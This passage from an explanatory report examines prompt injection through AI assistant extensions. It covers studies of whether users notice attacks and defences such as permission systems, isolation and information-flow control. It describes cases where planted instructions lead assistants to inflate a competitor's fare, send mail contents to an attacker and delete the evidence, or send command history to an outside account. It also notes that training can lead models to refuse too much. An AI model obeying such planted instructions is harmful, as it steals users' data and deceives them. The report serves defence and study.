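Wen then tried to work out a simple first test for each of six skills that analyse network records. Only one included a concrete example of its output, and that skill's file explained nearly everything needed for the test. For the other five, Wen had to read the accompanying code to find details such as the command to run or the contents of the report, so a user who can't read code could not have worked out the test.

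The percentages are approximate, because Wen didn't check the program's results against a person's reading of the files. A heading such as "Scope" could count as a statement of limits even if the text below it explained little. Wen also didn't ask users what they understood. Skills for office work may have better or worse descriptions than skills for security specialists.

Fuller descriptions would help people use honest skills, but they offer limited protection against a malicious skill because its author can write a detailed description that leaves out the theft. A clear description still gives an attentive user something to compare with the assistant's behaviour. If an expenses skill is supposed to produce one spreadsheet, an email to an outside address should look out of place, provided the assistant displays it.

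### Who is asking for permission?

Users may also misunderstand whom they are trusting. *Do Users Really Know Alexa?* (Zhang, Vardhan and colleagues, 2023) found this problem among users of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, whose third-party extensions are also called skills. In a survey of 124 users in the United States between May and September 2020, 71% said that Amazon or Alexa had requested and used a skill's permissions, such as access to the user's address or phone number. Nobody chose the correct answer, the third-party skill.

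Outside developers ran the skills on their own servers and could change them after Amazon's review, but some respondents considered the skills safe because they thought Amazon had made them. Zhang and colleagues call this misplaced trust, because an outside developer's skill benefits from Amazon's reputation.

Only 9.2% of respondents reported checking the descriptions in the permission prompt, although many more had looked at the prompt or knew that the skill needed permissions. Most understood familiar requests, such as access to an address, which the researchers attribute to experience with phone apps. Respondents did worse on permissions specific to Alexa, with 44% of answers correct overall. For the permission to create reminders, 46.3% chose an answer that described notifications instead.

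Respondents to the Alexa survey answered from memory, and some may have named Amazon because its app displayed the request. Today's chat assistants also give users more to read than a voice assistant does. Still, someone who adds a stranger's connector from inside ChatGPT or Claude sees the request in a well-known company's app, so they could plausibly make the same mistake, though the survey doesn't measure how often people make it now.

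### An experiment with compromised assistants

The most direct evidence on what users notice comes from an experiment in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 303 adults through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, without telling them beforehand that the study involved attacks. The participants were well educated and used AI often, 51.2% of them every day.

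Each participant used an assistant for three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report or answering email. The researchers set up an attack in every task. In five tasks, a document, web page or piece of code contained planted instructions. Three attacks exploited the assistant's memory, and one used a poisoned tool description. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an older model that had followed the attacks in 98.9% of trial runs, so participants nearly always had an attack that had worked to notice.

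Everyone received one of three kinds of warning. Some saw a single notice at the start, like a website's cookie banner. Others saw an icon and a short warning beside every answer. The rest got an alert when the assistant's output was suspicious, and couldn't continue working until they acknowledged it.

The researchers then asked whether participants had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

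| Warning | All participants | Technical professionals | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time notice | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Constant reminders | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alerts | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Some users noticed something odd without understanding it. With the one-time notice, only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. With interrupting alerts, the figure seems to be 17.2%, although the paper's text calls both numbers perception rates.

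The paper describes random assignment to balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but its results table lists groups of 183, 60 and 60. Both sets add up to 303, but only the table's counts reproduce the paper's overall rate of 14.1%, so the researchers probably used those. The groups would then not have been balanced as described, and differences between the people who received each warning could explain part of the gap.

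The percentages also seem to be shares of tasks, although the paper describes them as shares of people. No whole number of people out of 183 gives 8.6%, but 47 of their 549 tasks does. Elsewhere, the paper counts 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having noticed an attack, presumably in at least one of their three tasks. "Only 8.6% of participants noticed" therefore understates how many people noticed at least one attack, though missing a single attack can be enough to lose data.

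If the table's counts are right, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the one-time notice and the other two warnings, but it could explain the five-point difference between reminders and interrupting alerts. Every group received a warning, but the one-time notice may have been close to no warning, since only 24% of the people who received it remembered seeing it.

The experiment had no attack-free tasks, so it can't show whether warnings made participants better at recognising attacks or just more likely to call something odd. The interrupting alert also gave them a strong hint, because it appeared when the output was suspicious. Participants still reported nothing unusual in three-quarters of the tasks with that alert. A real product could show such an alert only if its software had already detected a possible attack, which the earlier tests of scanners show is hard.

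### The travel tool and the mail assistant

Two of the tasks closely resemble attacks through extensions. In the travel task, participants asked an assistant to compare travel options. The researchers had inserted an instruction into the description of one ride service's tool, telling the assistant to add $10 to a competitor's fare. The assistant then presented a sensible-looking comparison that favoured the attacker's service. Participants noticed something in 7.9% of cases with the one-time notice and 15% with interrupting alerts.

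In the mail task, participants asked the assistant to review and answer messages. One message instructed it to collect personal information from other emails, send it to the attacker, and delete the request and the reply. The rate rose from 9.3% to 15% with interrupting alerts. If 60 people received these alerts, about 20 did each task, so 15% represents only three people.

Interrupting alerts helped much more in two other tasks, raising the rate from 6.3% to 40% when the assistant wrote cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% when it searched the web. Li, Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort needed to check. The attack on the cover letter left a German spelling of "university" in an English document, which anyone reading it could see. A participant could discover the false fare only by looking up the competitor's price elsewhere. In the mail task, the assistant had deleted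 the most obvious evidence.

That explanation fits the results, but the tasks also differed in other ways and the groups were small. The explanation still suggests why a general warning may do little to protect users from a poisoned tool. A person who becomes suspicious still needs a quick way to check what happened, such as by seeing the fare before the assistant changed it or a list of messages sent.

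### Is a lack of security training the cause?

The 119 IT and technical professionals in the study did slightly worse than the other 184 participants with all three warnings. This suggests that technical knowledge is not enough to protect users, contrary to the common explanation that they fall for these attacks because nobody has trained them in security.

Li, Dai and colleagues call this an "expert's paradox". They suggest that professionals concentrated on the quality of the assistant's work and took for granted how the assistant produced it. One professional said they missed the warnings because they were "more focused on solving problems". In a task where the assistant recommended a malicious software package, none of the professionals who got the one-time notice spotted a problem, compared with 8.1% of the others.

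Technical skill gave no visible advantage, but the evidence that it makes people more vulnerable is weak. Across all the warnings, the percentages correspond to about 44 of 357 tasks for professionals (12.3%) and 84 of 552 for everyone else (15.2%), a gap that could easily arise by chance. The result for the software package is consistent with none of 22 professionals and three of 37 others.

Technical skill is also different from security training. A programmer may never have heard of prompt injection, while an office manager may have learned to check the recipient before approving an email. The researchers classified people by technical background, not security training, and didn't train one group and compare it with another. Their results therefore can't show that security training doesn't work, or that a lack of it caused the low rates.

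Participants who habitually questioned what the assistant did, which the researchers call a "security mindset", noticed more. Those who reported relying on their own judgment noticed something in 19.6% of tasks, compared with 14.1% for all participants, which implies about 11% for the rest.

Reverse causation may explain some of this association. After the task, participants reported how they had judged the output, so noticing a problem could have led them to say that they had used their own judgment. Similarly, people who trusted the assistant little during a task noticed attacks about three times as often as those who trusted it more, but seeing something strange could have lowered their trust.

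Measuring attitudes beforehand avoids that problem, but the results conflict. In one table, people who noticed an attack had started with slightly less trust in AI than the others (an average of 3.68 versus 3.96 on a five-point scale). In another, trust before the tasks made no difference to how often people noticed attacks. Some statistical results also differ between the text and the tables. The result for how often people say they check an AI's work is statistically significant in one but not in the other.

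Earlier problems with AI were more consistently associated with noticing an attack. Among people who noticed an attack, 81% reported such problems, compared with 65% of those who did not notice one. The association appears in both analyses, but it doesn't show that bad experiences make people better at spotting attacks. Three-quarters of participants felt sure they could identify problems with AI, but they noticed attacks no more often than less confident people did.

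Lack of training explains at most part of why users do not notice. A short course could teach people that a mail assistant may receive instructions from strangers, and which details to check before approving a message. It couldn't help them see a recipient that the approval prompt leaves out, or a correct fare that isn't on the screen.

### Approval prompts and habit

People who see the same approval request many times without any bad result tend to stop reading it, an effect psychologists call habituation. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 20 times a day, or 4,600 times in a year of 230 working days. If one of those requests is malicious, a user who approves everything without reading will be right 4,599 times. Reading each request carefully would take effort and almost never reveal a problem.

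*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how people oversee assistants. It studies dark patterns, which are website designs that push people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box to share personal data. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, an assistant that uses a web browser, on eight others. The supervised tasks were recordings, which participants could pause, let continue to signal approval, or skip if they disagreed.

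Participants working alone often complied out of habit. Some created an account that a website didn't really require, because they were used to websites asking for one. When supervising the assistant, participants mostly accepted its choices until it did something unexpected. They also focused on what the assistant was doing, and several didn't look at the other products on a page. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising and 59% when working alone.

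Supervision nevertheless improved the results. The paper reports better avoidance in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table shows higher rates in ten, equal rates in four and lower rates in two. Even when participants hadn't identified a trick, they often avoided it by stopping the task when the assistant did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them.

Participants also examined the assistant's actions almost every time it asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order. This counts against the idea that people automatically approve everything. But Tang and colleagues tested each person for only about an hour, with pre-recorded actions and fictional personal information. Habituation takes longer to develop, so the experiment can't show how people respond after seeing many such prompts on their own computers.

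*Are You Sure?* has the same limitation. Its participants spent about 40 minutes on the whole study, and the interrupting alerts warned of a real attack. In everyday use, most alerts would probably be false alarms, and people would learn to dismiss them. Even during the study, some participants became less cautious as the assistant performed well. One teacher, who had previously believed in checking AI output two or three times, decided that this assistant "was just fine".

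Warnings can also reassure people. Participants who saw reminders or alerts but missed the attack often reported trusting AI more afterwards, and one said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". With interrupting alerts, people who missed the attacks rated the experience as more pleasant (4.59 out of 5) than those who noticed one (3.96). Li, Dai and colleagues take the high ratings as a sign that users value interruptions, but the interruptions had failed to protect the people who gave the highest ratings.

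Even an attentive user would have missed the theft in the earlier PowerPoint and Cursor demonstrations, because the approval prompt either never appeared or left out the stolen data. Showing fewer prompts might make users less likely to approve them out of habit, but a prompt also has to show the detail that would reveal the attack, such as the recipient of an email or the file being uploaded.

### Practice with simulated attacks

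Li, Dai and colleagues propose a "security flight simulator" in which users of AI assistants can experience an attack safely and learn from their mistakes. Many companies already do something similar by sending their staff fake phishing emails. After the researchers' experiment, more than 90% of the participants who had noticed an attack with reminders or interrupting alerts said they would be more cautious in future.

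The idea is reasonable, but this result is weak evidence that it works. The figure covers only people who had noticed an attack, and they may already have been more sceptical than the other participants. Participants had also just answered questions about AI safety, some of which disclosed the attacks, so it would have been natural for them to promise more caution.

Before the tasks, 75.9% of the study's participants said they often or always double-checked an AI's output, yet they noticed attacks at almost the same rate as those who reported checking less often (8.26% and 8.22%). Reported caution didn't predict who would notice an attack during the study, so it may not predict who will notice one later.

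Greater caution can also lead people to refuse legitimate requests. A salesperson who rejects every email the assistant wants to send will avoid some thefts but lose much of the assistant's benefit. To measure whether practice helps, researchers could train some people and not others, then test both groups a month later with unfamiliar attacks mixed into ordinary tasks. They would need to count the legitimate actions people refused as well as the attacks they missed.

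## Limiting what a misled assistant can do

Models still follow some planted instructions, and users don't notice most of the results. Developers and employers therefore also need limits that hold after an attack has misled the model. Ordinary software can enforce these limits by refusing an action regardless of why the model proposed it. However, every limit blocks some legitimate work and leaves some attacks possible.

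### Permissions for each extension

A phone blocks an app from using the camera unless the developer has declared that the app uses it. The Agent Skills standard has no equivalent rule. A skill's developer can list the tools it uses, but Li and colleagues point out that the standard doesn't require assistants to enforce the list. Even when a product restricts its skills, they argue, nobody can tell whether the limits are tight enough, because developers never had to state what their skills need.

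*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts the permission system that phones use for apps. Each skill comes with a list of permissions, such as reading files or posting to the web. Whenever the assistant tries to use a tool, the software identifies which permission the action needs, then allows the action, asks the user or refuses. If the action runs a script, a separate model first reads the script to check what else it would do.

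In one example, a skill for editing Word documents contains a planted line about running a backup script. The script would send the document to the attacker, which requires permission to post to the web. The skill's list of permissions doesn't include that one, so the software blocks the script without having to determine whether the backup is genuine.

Pan and colleagues tested 50 skills from SKILL-INJECT on three assistants. Attack success fell from 35.3% to 20.7% for context-dependent attacks and from 36.7% to 18.0% for obvious ones. On Gemini CLI, 54% of the context-dependent attacks still worked. The number of legitimate tasks completed on Codex CLI fell from 40 to 32 out of 41, though the researchers describe the loss of legitimate work as slight. The number didn't change on the other two assistants. Token use rose by about a quarter.

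The set-up helped the defence in one way, because the researchers wrote each permission list from the clean version of the skill. A malicious author would write the list too, and could include web access. On the other hand, the software automatically approved everything on the list, and a real user might have refused some of it. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes an isolated environment in which a skill can't reach anything outside its declared list, even if it tries to gain more access while running. This protection also depends on what the skill's author puts on the list.

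A permission granted at installation can be right for one request but excessive for another. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real skill called "deep-work", which records periods of concentrated work and charts them. When a user asks for last week's chart, the skill also instructs the assistant to send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with the computer's network settings and command history.

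To find such cases, their system generates tasks that suit a skill, then reruns each task with one action removed. An action is excessive if the request didn't authorise it or if the task succeeds without it. Of 68,312 real skills, 6,590 (9.6%) took at least one excessive action. Many of the skills' developers may have meant no harm, since broad instructions can also lead to excessive actions. The researchers then rewrote skills so that these actions ran only when the task called for them. This cut the number of excessive actions by 88.56%, and the assistant still completed every test task. The method can't cover behaviour that appears in neither the skill's files nor the test runs, such as actions prompted by an outside page that someone changes later.

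Setting permissions one extension at a time also misses dangerous combinations, such as the contracts folder, news skill and messaging connector described earlier. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) addresses this by recording what each skill can receive, produce and affect, so that software can look for risky chains of skills that seem harmless separately.

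### Isolation and network limits

Isolation means running an assistant's code where it can't reach the rest of the user's computer or network. Anthropic runs Cowork, its assistant for office tasks, in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers, so a malicious script can't search the user's office network. Anthropic removes the environment when the session ends.

Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that isolation limits where code runs but not what Claude reads or does through the access a user has granted. An isolated assistant can still read a connected mailbox and send from it. Cowork's network limits don't apply to connectors or to the tools that search the web and fetch pages. Some plugins also include connectors that run on the user's own computer, with the same permissions as any other program there.

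In the earlier sales example, network limits would stop a script from uploading the client comparison, but the assistant could still email it to the "formatting service" through the mail connector.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, goes further by switching off features that could carry data out. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* (2026) explains that browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. An attacker therefore can't get stolen text out by hiding it in a web address that the assistant opens. The tradeoff is that users see older pages and have fewer features.

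Planted text can still reach the model, for example in a stored page. Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) also points out that apps, OpenAI's name for connectors, can have their own network access. Many companies can't work without apps, so administrators choose which ones to allow, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. If they allow an app that can send email, an attacker could still use it to get data out.

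### Approval for fewer actions

An assistant should ask for approval only before actions that send something out or can't easily be undone, such as emailing, sharing, paying and deleting. If it asks about everything, people get into the habit of clicking "allow". Limiting the requests also lets the assistant read and draft without interruption. Reading private data does little harm by itself if every action that could send the data out requires approval.

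The difficulty is in finding every way out. Copilot Cowork's prompts missed one, because they didn't cover messages to its own user.

Anthropic's Cowork has three modes. In manual mode, the user approves actions. In automatic mode, Claude checks actions before they run and blocks those it judges unsafe. In the third mode, actions run unchecked. However, automatic mode doesn't screen connector tools that the user has set to "Always allow" unless the connector marks the tool as destructive, and a malicious developer could leave that mark off.

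Anthropic recommends manual approval when someone first uses a plugin, and whenever a mistake would be hard to reverse. Cowork also asks before permanently deleting files, though not when Claude operates the computer through the screen. Approval is least practical for scheduled tasks, which run when nobody is watching, so Anthropic advises against scheduling anything that sends messages or makes purchases.

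### Employers' lists of allowed extensions

An employer can restrict staff to extensions that someone has reviewed. A salesperson then couldn't add an unreviewed skill from an Instagram advertisement, however convincing it looked. Reviews take up the reviewer's time and delay staff, who may get around the restriction if the wait is too long.

How a skill gets onto the list affects whether its updates are reviewed. Anthropic's *Use skills in Claude* describes two ways for employees to share skills. If an employee shares a skill directly with colleagues, those colleagues automatically receive every later version. If the employee publishes it to a company library that requires review, colleagues keep the approved version until a reviewer accepts the next one. An employer that wants its review to be effective should therefore restrict direct sharing too.

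Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* advises reviewers to read every file in a skill, run its scripts in isolation and check where any web addresses lead. It also advises against letting authors review their own skills and suggests giving each department only the skills it needs for its work.

The controls differ in how finely they divide access. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, permission to install a plugin is separate from access to the apps inside it. An administrator could allow a sales plugin but block its connection to the customer database. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* describes one switch in Cowork that controls both the assistant and its plugins.

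A list of approved extensions does not block malicious instructions in a stranger's email that arrives through an approved connector. It also works only if approved extensions stay the same, and a connector on someone else's server may change.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers also train the models themselves to give some sources of instructions priority over others. OpenAI calls this an instruction hierarchy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust*, the system's rules come first, then the developer, then the user, then text from tools. If a web page contains an instruction that conflicts with the user's request, the model should follow the user.

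*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of training exercises in which instructions from different sources conflict. Simple programs, not another model, score the answers, and the model learns from the scores. However, a model can score well by refusing too much. Training GPT-5-Mini on these exercises raised its robustness from 84.1% to 94.1%, so it still got some conflicts wrong.

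A skill has no natural place in this order. The assistant usually loads SKILL.md by reading a file, which suggests the lowest rank. But at that rank the model might ignore the formatting rules the user installed the skill for. If the skill has the user's rank instead, any line an attacker has planted in it also has that rank.

Ranking third-party instructions just below the user's would help when the user or employer has forbidden the planted step, but often neither has. A planted step that makes a backup doesn't conflict with a request for a new slide, for example, so the ranking doesn't determine whether the assistant should follow it. Even when there is a clear conflict, the assistant may still follow the planted step, as the older models in SKILL-INJECT often did when a policy in the system prompt forbade it.

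### Tracking where data came from

Software can also decide which actions are safe based on the source of the text that influenced them. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) attach two labels to every piece of data. One records whether the data came from a trusted source, and the other lists who may read it.

When the assistant combines data, the labels combine too. Anything made partly from untrusted text is untrusted. If Anna, Ben and Chloe may read one file, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both:

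{Anna, Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ben, Chloe, Dev} = {Ben, Chloe}

The software can then apply two rules before each tool call. Untrusted text must not lead to an action with consequences, such as sending email. Information may go only to people its label allows to read it. The second rule doesn't stop an injection, but it limits what the attacker gains.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to their manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address.

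1. The software labels the user's request as trusted.
2. It fetches the emails and labels their text as untrusted, because anyone could have written it.
3. The emails enter the context, so everything the model produces from then on is untrusted too.
4. The model obeys the planted order and proposes an email to the attacker.
5. The software checks the labels, finds that untrusted text could have influenced the proposal, and refuses to send the email.

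Step 5 does not depend on recognising the attack, so a politely worded order would fail just as a crude one would. Unfortunately, the summary for the manager would also fail, because the model would propose that email from the same untrusted context.

An assistant can limit the harm from an order planted in an email by settling its plan before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to summarise some emails and send the result to their manager, it can plan the steps from the request alone. The software fetches the emails and stores them under a label such as "emails 1", and the planning model receives only the label. A second model, which has no tools, writes the summary, and the software stores it as "summary 1", again without passing the text to the planning model. The planning model then has the software send "summary 1" to the manager. The planted order can still spoil the summary,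 but it can't add a recipient.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) names CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) and FIDES (Costa et al.) as systems that use this pattern. Both keep untrusted data out of the planning model's context.

Some plans depend on what an email says, for example when the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting someone requests. FIDES can limit the second model to answering yes or no. A one-word answer leaves an attacker little room for instructions, though it could still cause an unwanted calendar entry.

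Costa and colleagues tested these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. An ordinary assistant using GPT-4o without checks carried out 152 attacks. With the checks on, they counted no successful attacks for any design. They excluded cases that the benchmark misjudged or their rules allowed, including some in which the attacker changed only the text the user would read.

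The protection was expensive. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that each design completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Design | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary assistant with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The 8% increase in completed tasks reported in the paper's summary is relative to a basic design under the same checks. Averaged over the four settings, the unprotected assistant completed 84% of tasks and FIDES 50%. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o mishandling the stored labels. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, so current models would probably lose less.

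The larger problem for extensions is that Costa and colleagues treat tool descriptions as trusted, as a company might when it writes its own tools. A description from a third-party connector would enter the planning model's context labeled as trusted, and an instruction planted in it could shape the plan from the start.

### When the skill supplies part of the plan

Schmotz and colleagues object that designs of this kind don't fit skills at all. These designs depend on the assistant being able to work out its actions from a trusted source, such as the user's request. But people install skills because the request doesn't contain the steps, and the assistant learns them from SKILL.md after the task has begun.

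FIDES ran into the same problem in its own tests. Many banking tasks asked the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file made the context untrusted, so the software blocked most payments and account changes, as intended. Labelling the file as trusted would have allowed the tasks to go ahead, along with any instructions an attacker had planted in the file.

A design from November 2026 offers a partial answer. Gao, Liu and He (2026), in *RuntimeTickets*, let the skill supply whatever steps it likes and check only what leaves the computer. Before the task starts, the system draws up a "ticket" that states what the task has to deliver. Ordinary software then compares every outgoing message with the ticket. It allows a message only if all three of these conditions hold:

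- The recipient is the one the task names.
- The content passes a check for the kind of document the task should produce.
- The amount already sent plus the amount in this message is no more than the task's limit.

A skill might draft a report and email it to a client. A malicious version also emails a file of passwords to the same address, where an attacker might be able to read it. A list of approved recipients would let both messages through. The ticket for this task allows only one message, containing a report, so it blocks the email with the passwords.

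A language model reads the skill to help write the ticket, so text planted in the skill might influence the model. But the ticket can only narrow what the employer has already allowed, and it doesn't change after the task starts.

The researchers ran malicious and harmless versions of published skills on real assistants. The results below count only attacks that the assistant actually attempted.

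| Defence | Attempted attacks that got through | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed list of permitted destinations | 75.0% | 5.7% |
| *RuntimeTickets* | 0% | 0% |

In a separate test on Claude Code, the assistant attempted the attack in 22.2% of the attack runs, and SkillGuard blocked none of these attempts. It checked the type of action in each command but not the destination.

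These results somewhat overstate how well the ticket would work in practice. Gao and colleagues gave the system the correct recipient, content check and limit for each task, and the model had to link them to lines in the skill. In an office, something would have to derive those facts from a request such as "deal with my inbox", which doesn't name a recipient. The legitimate deliveries in the test were also unencrypted, while the planted ones were encrypted. The software held back some attacks because it couldn't read them, so it would also have trouble with legitimate encrypted messages. A ticket also wouldn't stop a skill from deleting local files, and it might not stop one from slipping a client's details into a report that looks valid.

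Still, the design shows that software can fix the outcome of a task without knowing every step in advance, provided the task has a definite product and recipient.

### Predicting what the user would allow

All these designs need someone to decide what the assistant may do. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues propose that a model learn to make those decisions for the user. They argue that permissions granted at installation come too early, because nobody knows yet which data a request will need. Asking each time would interrupt work the assistant is supposed to do alone.

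Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* describes a study that began by having 205 people train a simulated assistant on a website by deciding which data it could share with various tools. About 95% of participants allowed automatic sharing at least once. More people chose "always share" for entertainment (56%) than for finance (22%). When the assistant asked for data that didn't belong in the task, the proportion choosing "always share" fell from about 83% to 74%.

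The researchers then built a model that predicts a person's decisions from their earlier ones and from those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time. Its accuracy was 66.9% for users with no history, and one to four earlier queries added 10.8%. When the model made only the predictions in which it was highly confident, its accuracy reached 94.4%, but it left the other decisions open. The paper's introduction mentions 74.1% of the data when discussing these predictions, but it is unclear whether the model answered that share or skipped it.

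At 85.1% accuracy, an assistant that made 20 such decisions a day would get about three wrong. Accuracy here also measures how often the assistant agrees with the user, not whether its decisions are safe. About 90% of participants shared information that a task didn't need in at least some scenarios, and a model that learns from them will learn to do the same.

Brian Sathianathan, chief technology officer of the software company Iterate.ai, told Help Net Security that text an attacker planted in a document or tool description might gradually change which data the system treats as necessary. The permission model would then approve a theft while appearing to follow the user's preferences. This is a warning, not a test result. Wu, Yang and colleagues plan to prevent the assistant from accessing the permission model directly, which would make the model harder to manipulate. But the model still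 needs input on what data a tool requests and why, and a malicious tool's developer can write that explanation.

Predicted permissions seem most useful for harmless, repetitive choices, such as sharing a home city with a weather tool. For bank details or customer records, a fixed rule is safer than even a good prediction.

### What vendors promise and advise

Vendors review some extensions but promise little about the result. Anthropic's directory marks connectors as Verified or Community, and connectors that users add themselves are Custom. Anthropic tests the tools of a Verified connector for quality and compatibility. It screens Community connectors without reviewing them in depth, and reminds users of this before they connect one. It doesn't review Custom connectors. Even the testing for Verified connectors isn't a security audit, and the developer can change the tools afterwards.

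Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* describes an automatic check of skills and plugins that returns pass, warn or fail. Users can still use a skill that gets a warning once they acknowledge it, while a failure blocks the skill unless an authorised person overrides the result. The check is available only on Enterprise plans, where it is on by default for organisations that hadn't chosen a setting before 2 October 2026. It doesn't cover connectors or anything already in the organisation when scanning began.

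OpenAI puts more weight on administrators' choices. Its *App Security Whitepaper* describes a central directory through which administrators control access to apps, and Lockdown Mode adds restrictions to their existing settings. OpenAI has also introduced "Elevated Risk" labels in ChatGPT.

A documented safeguard can cover less than its description suggests, as with Microsoft's approval prompts in Copilot Cowork. A vendor may also leave an older product unfixed, as with Google and Gemini CLI.

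Anthropic tells Cowork users that they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including messages, purchases and scheduled tasks. In the same guide, it tells them to watch for unexpected patterns rather than expect to check every command. Anthropic therefore holds users responsible for actions it doesn't expect them to inspect, though its position doesn't decide who would be liable in court.

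Anthropic recommends using skills from trusted sources and reading the files of any other skill before using it, even if a colleague sent it. People who can't read scripts can follow only part of this advice.

### Measures for a small firm

A small firm without security staff usually can't write permission lists or track data labels, and its plan may not include scanning. It can still choose what access to grant and which extensions to add.

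The most useful step is to avoid giving one assistant private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out at the same time, because the thefts demonstrated on Copilot Cowork, ChatGPT and Agentforce all needed access to private data and a way for the attacker to receive it. A firm could turn off the mail and customer connectors before trying a new skill, or try the skill in a separate account with no connectors and no real data. Anthropic's *Getting started with custom connectors using remote MCP* similarly advises enabling only the tools that matter for the conversation.

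Next, an employee should send any email the assistant drafts, using the ordinary mail program, after checking the recipient and attachments. The firm should switch off the connector's send tool if the product allows it. If it doesn't, a written rule requiring approval for outside messages can help. In the earlier email experiment, such a rule stopped GPT-5.4 completely but not GPT-5.2, so it is weaker than removing the tool.

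The firm can also limit what a connected account can see. An account that can open only current clients' files can't expose the rest. The owner should disconnect unused services. Anthropic lets users do this at any time in the settings. These limits work regardless of how the attacker misleads the model.

Many skills contain only written instructions, which an employee can write without programming. A firm that needs its slides in a house style can write its own skill describing that style instead of downloading a stranger's. This avoids malicious authors like those behind the ClawHub campaign. If the firm does need an outside extension, a known publisher is a better sign of safety than star or download counts, which attackers have borrowed and inflated.

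In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of poisoned tools, the choice of model usually mattered far more than the choice of framework. Using a stronger model to handle a firm's mail gives some protection, though that model may also find more to leak when an attack works.

ChatGPT users who handle sensitive material can turn on Lockdown Mode. AlternativeTo's *OpenAI rolls out Lockdown Mode to more ChatGPT users* reports that OpenAI has begun offering it to personal accounts, including free ones, and to small businesses that sign up online. Lockdown Mode closes the web routes that several ChatGPT attacks used, but a firm using it still has to decide which apps to leave connected.
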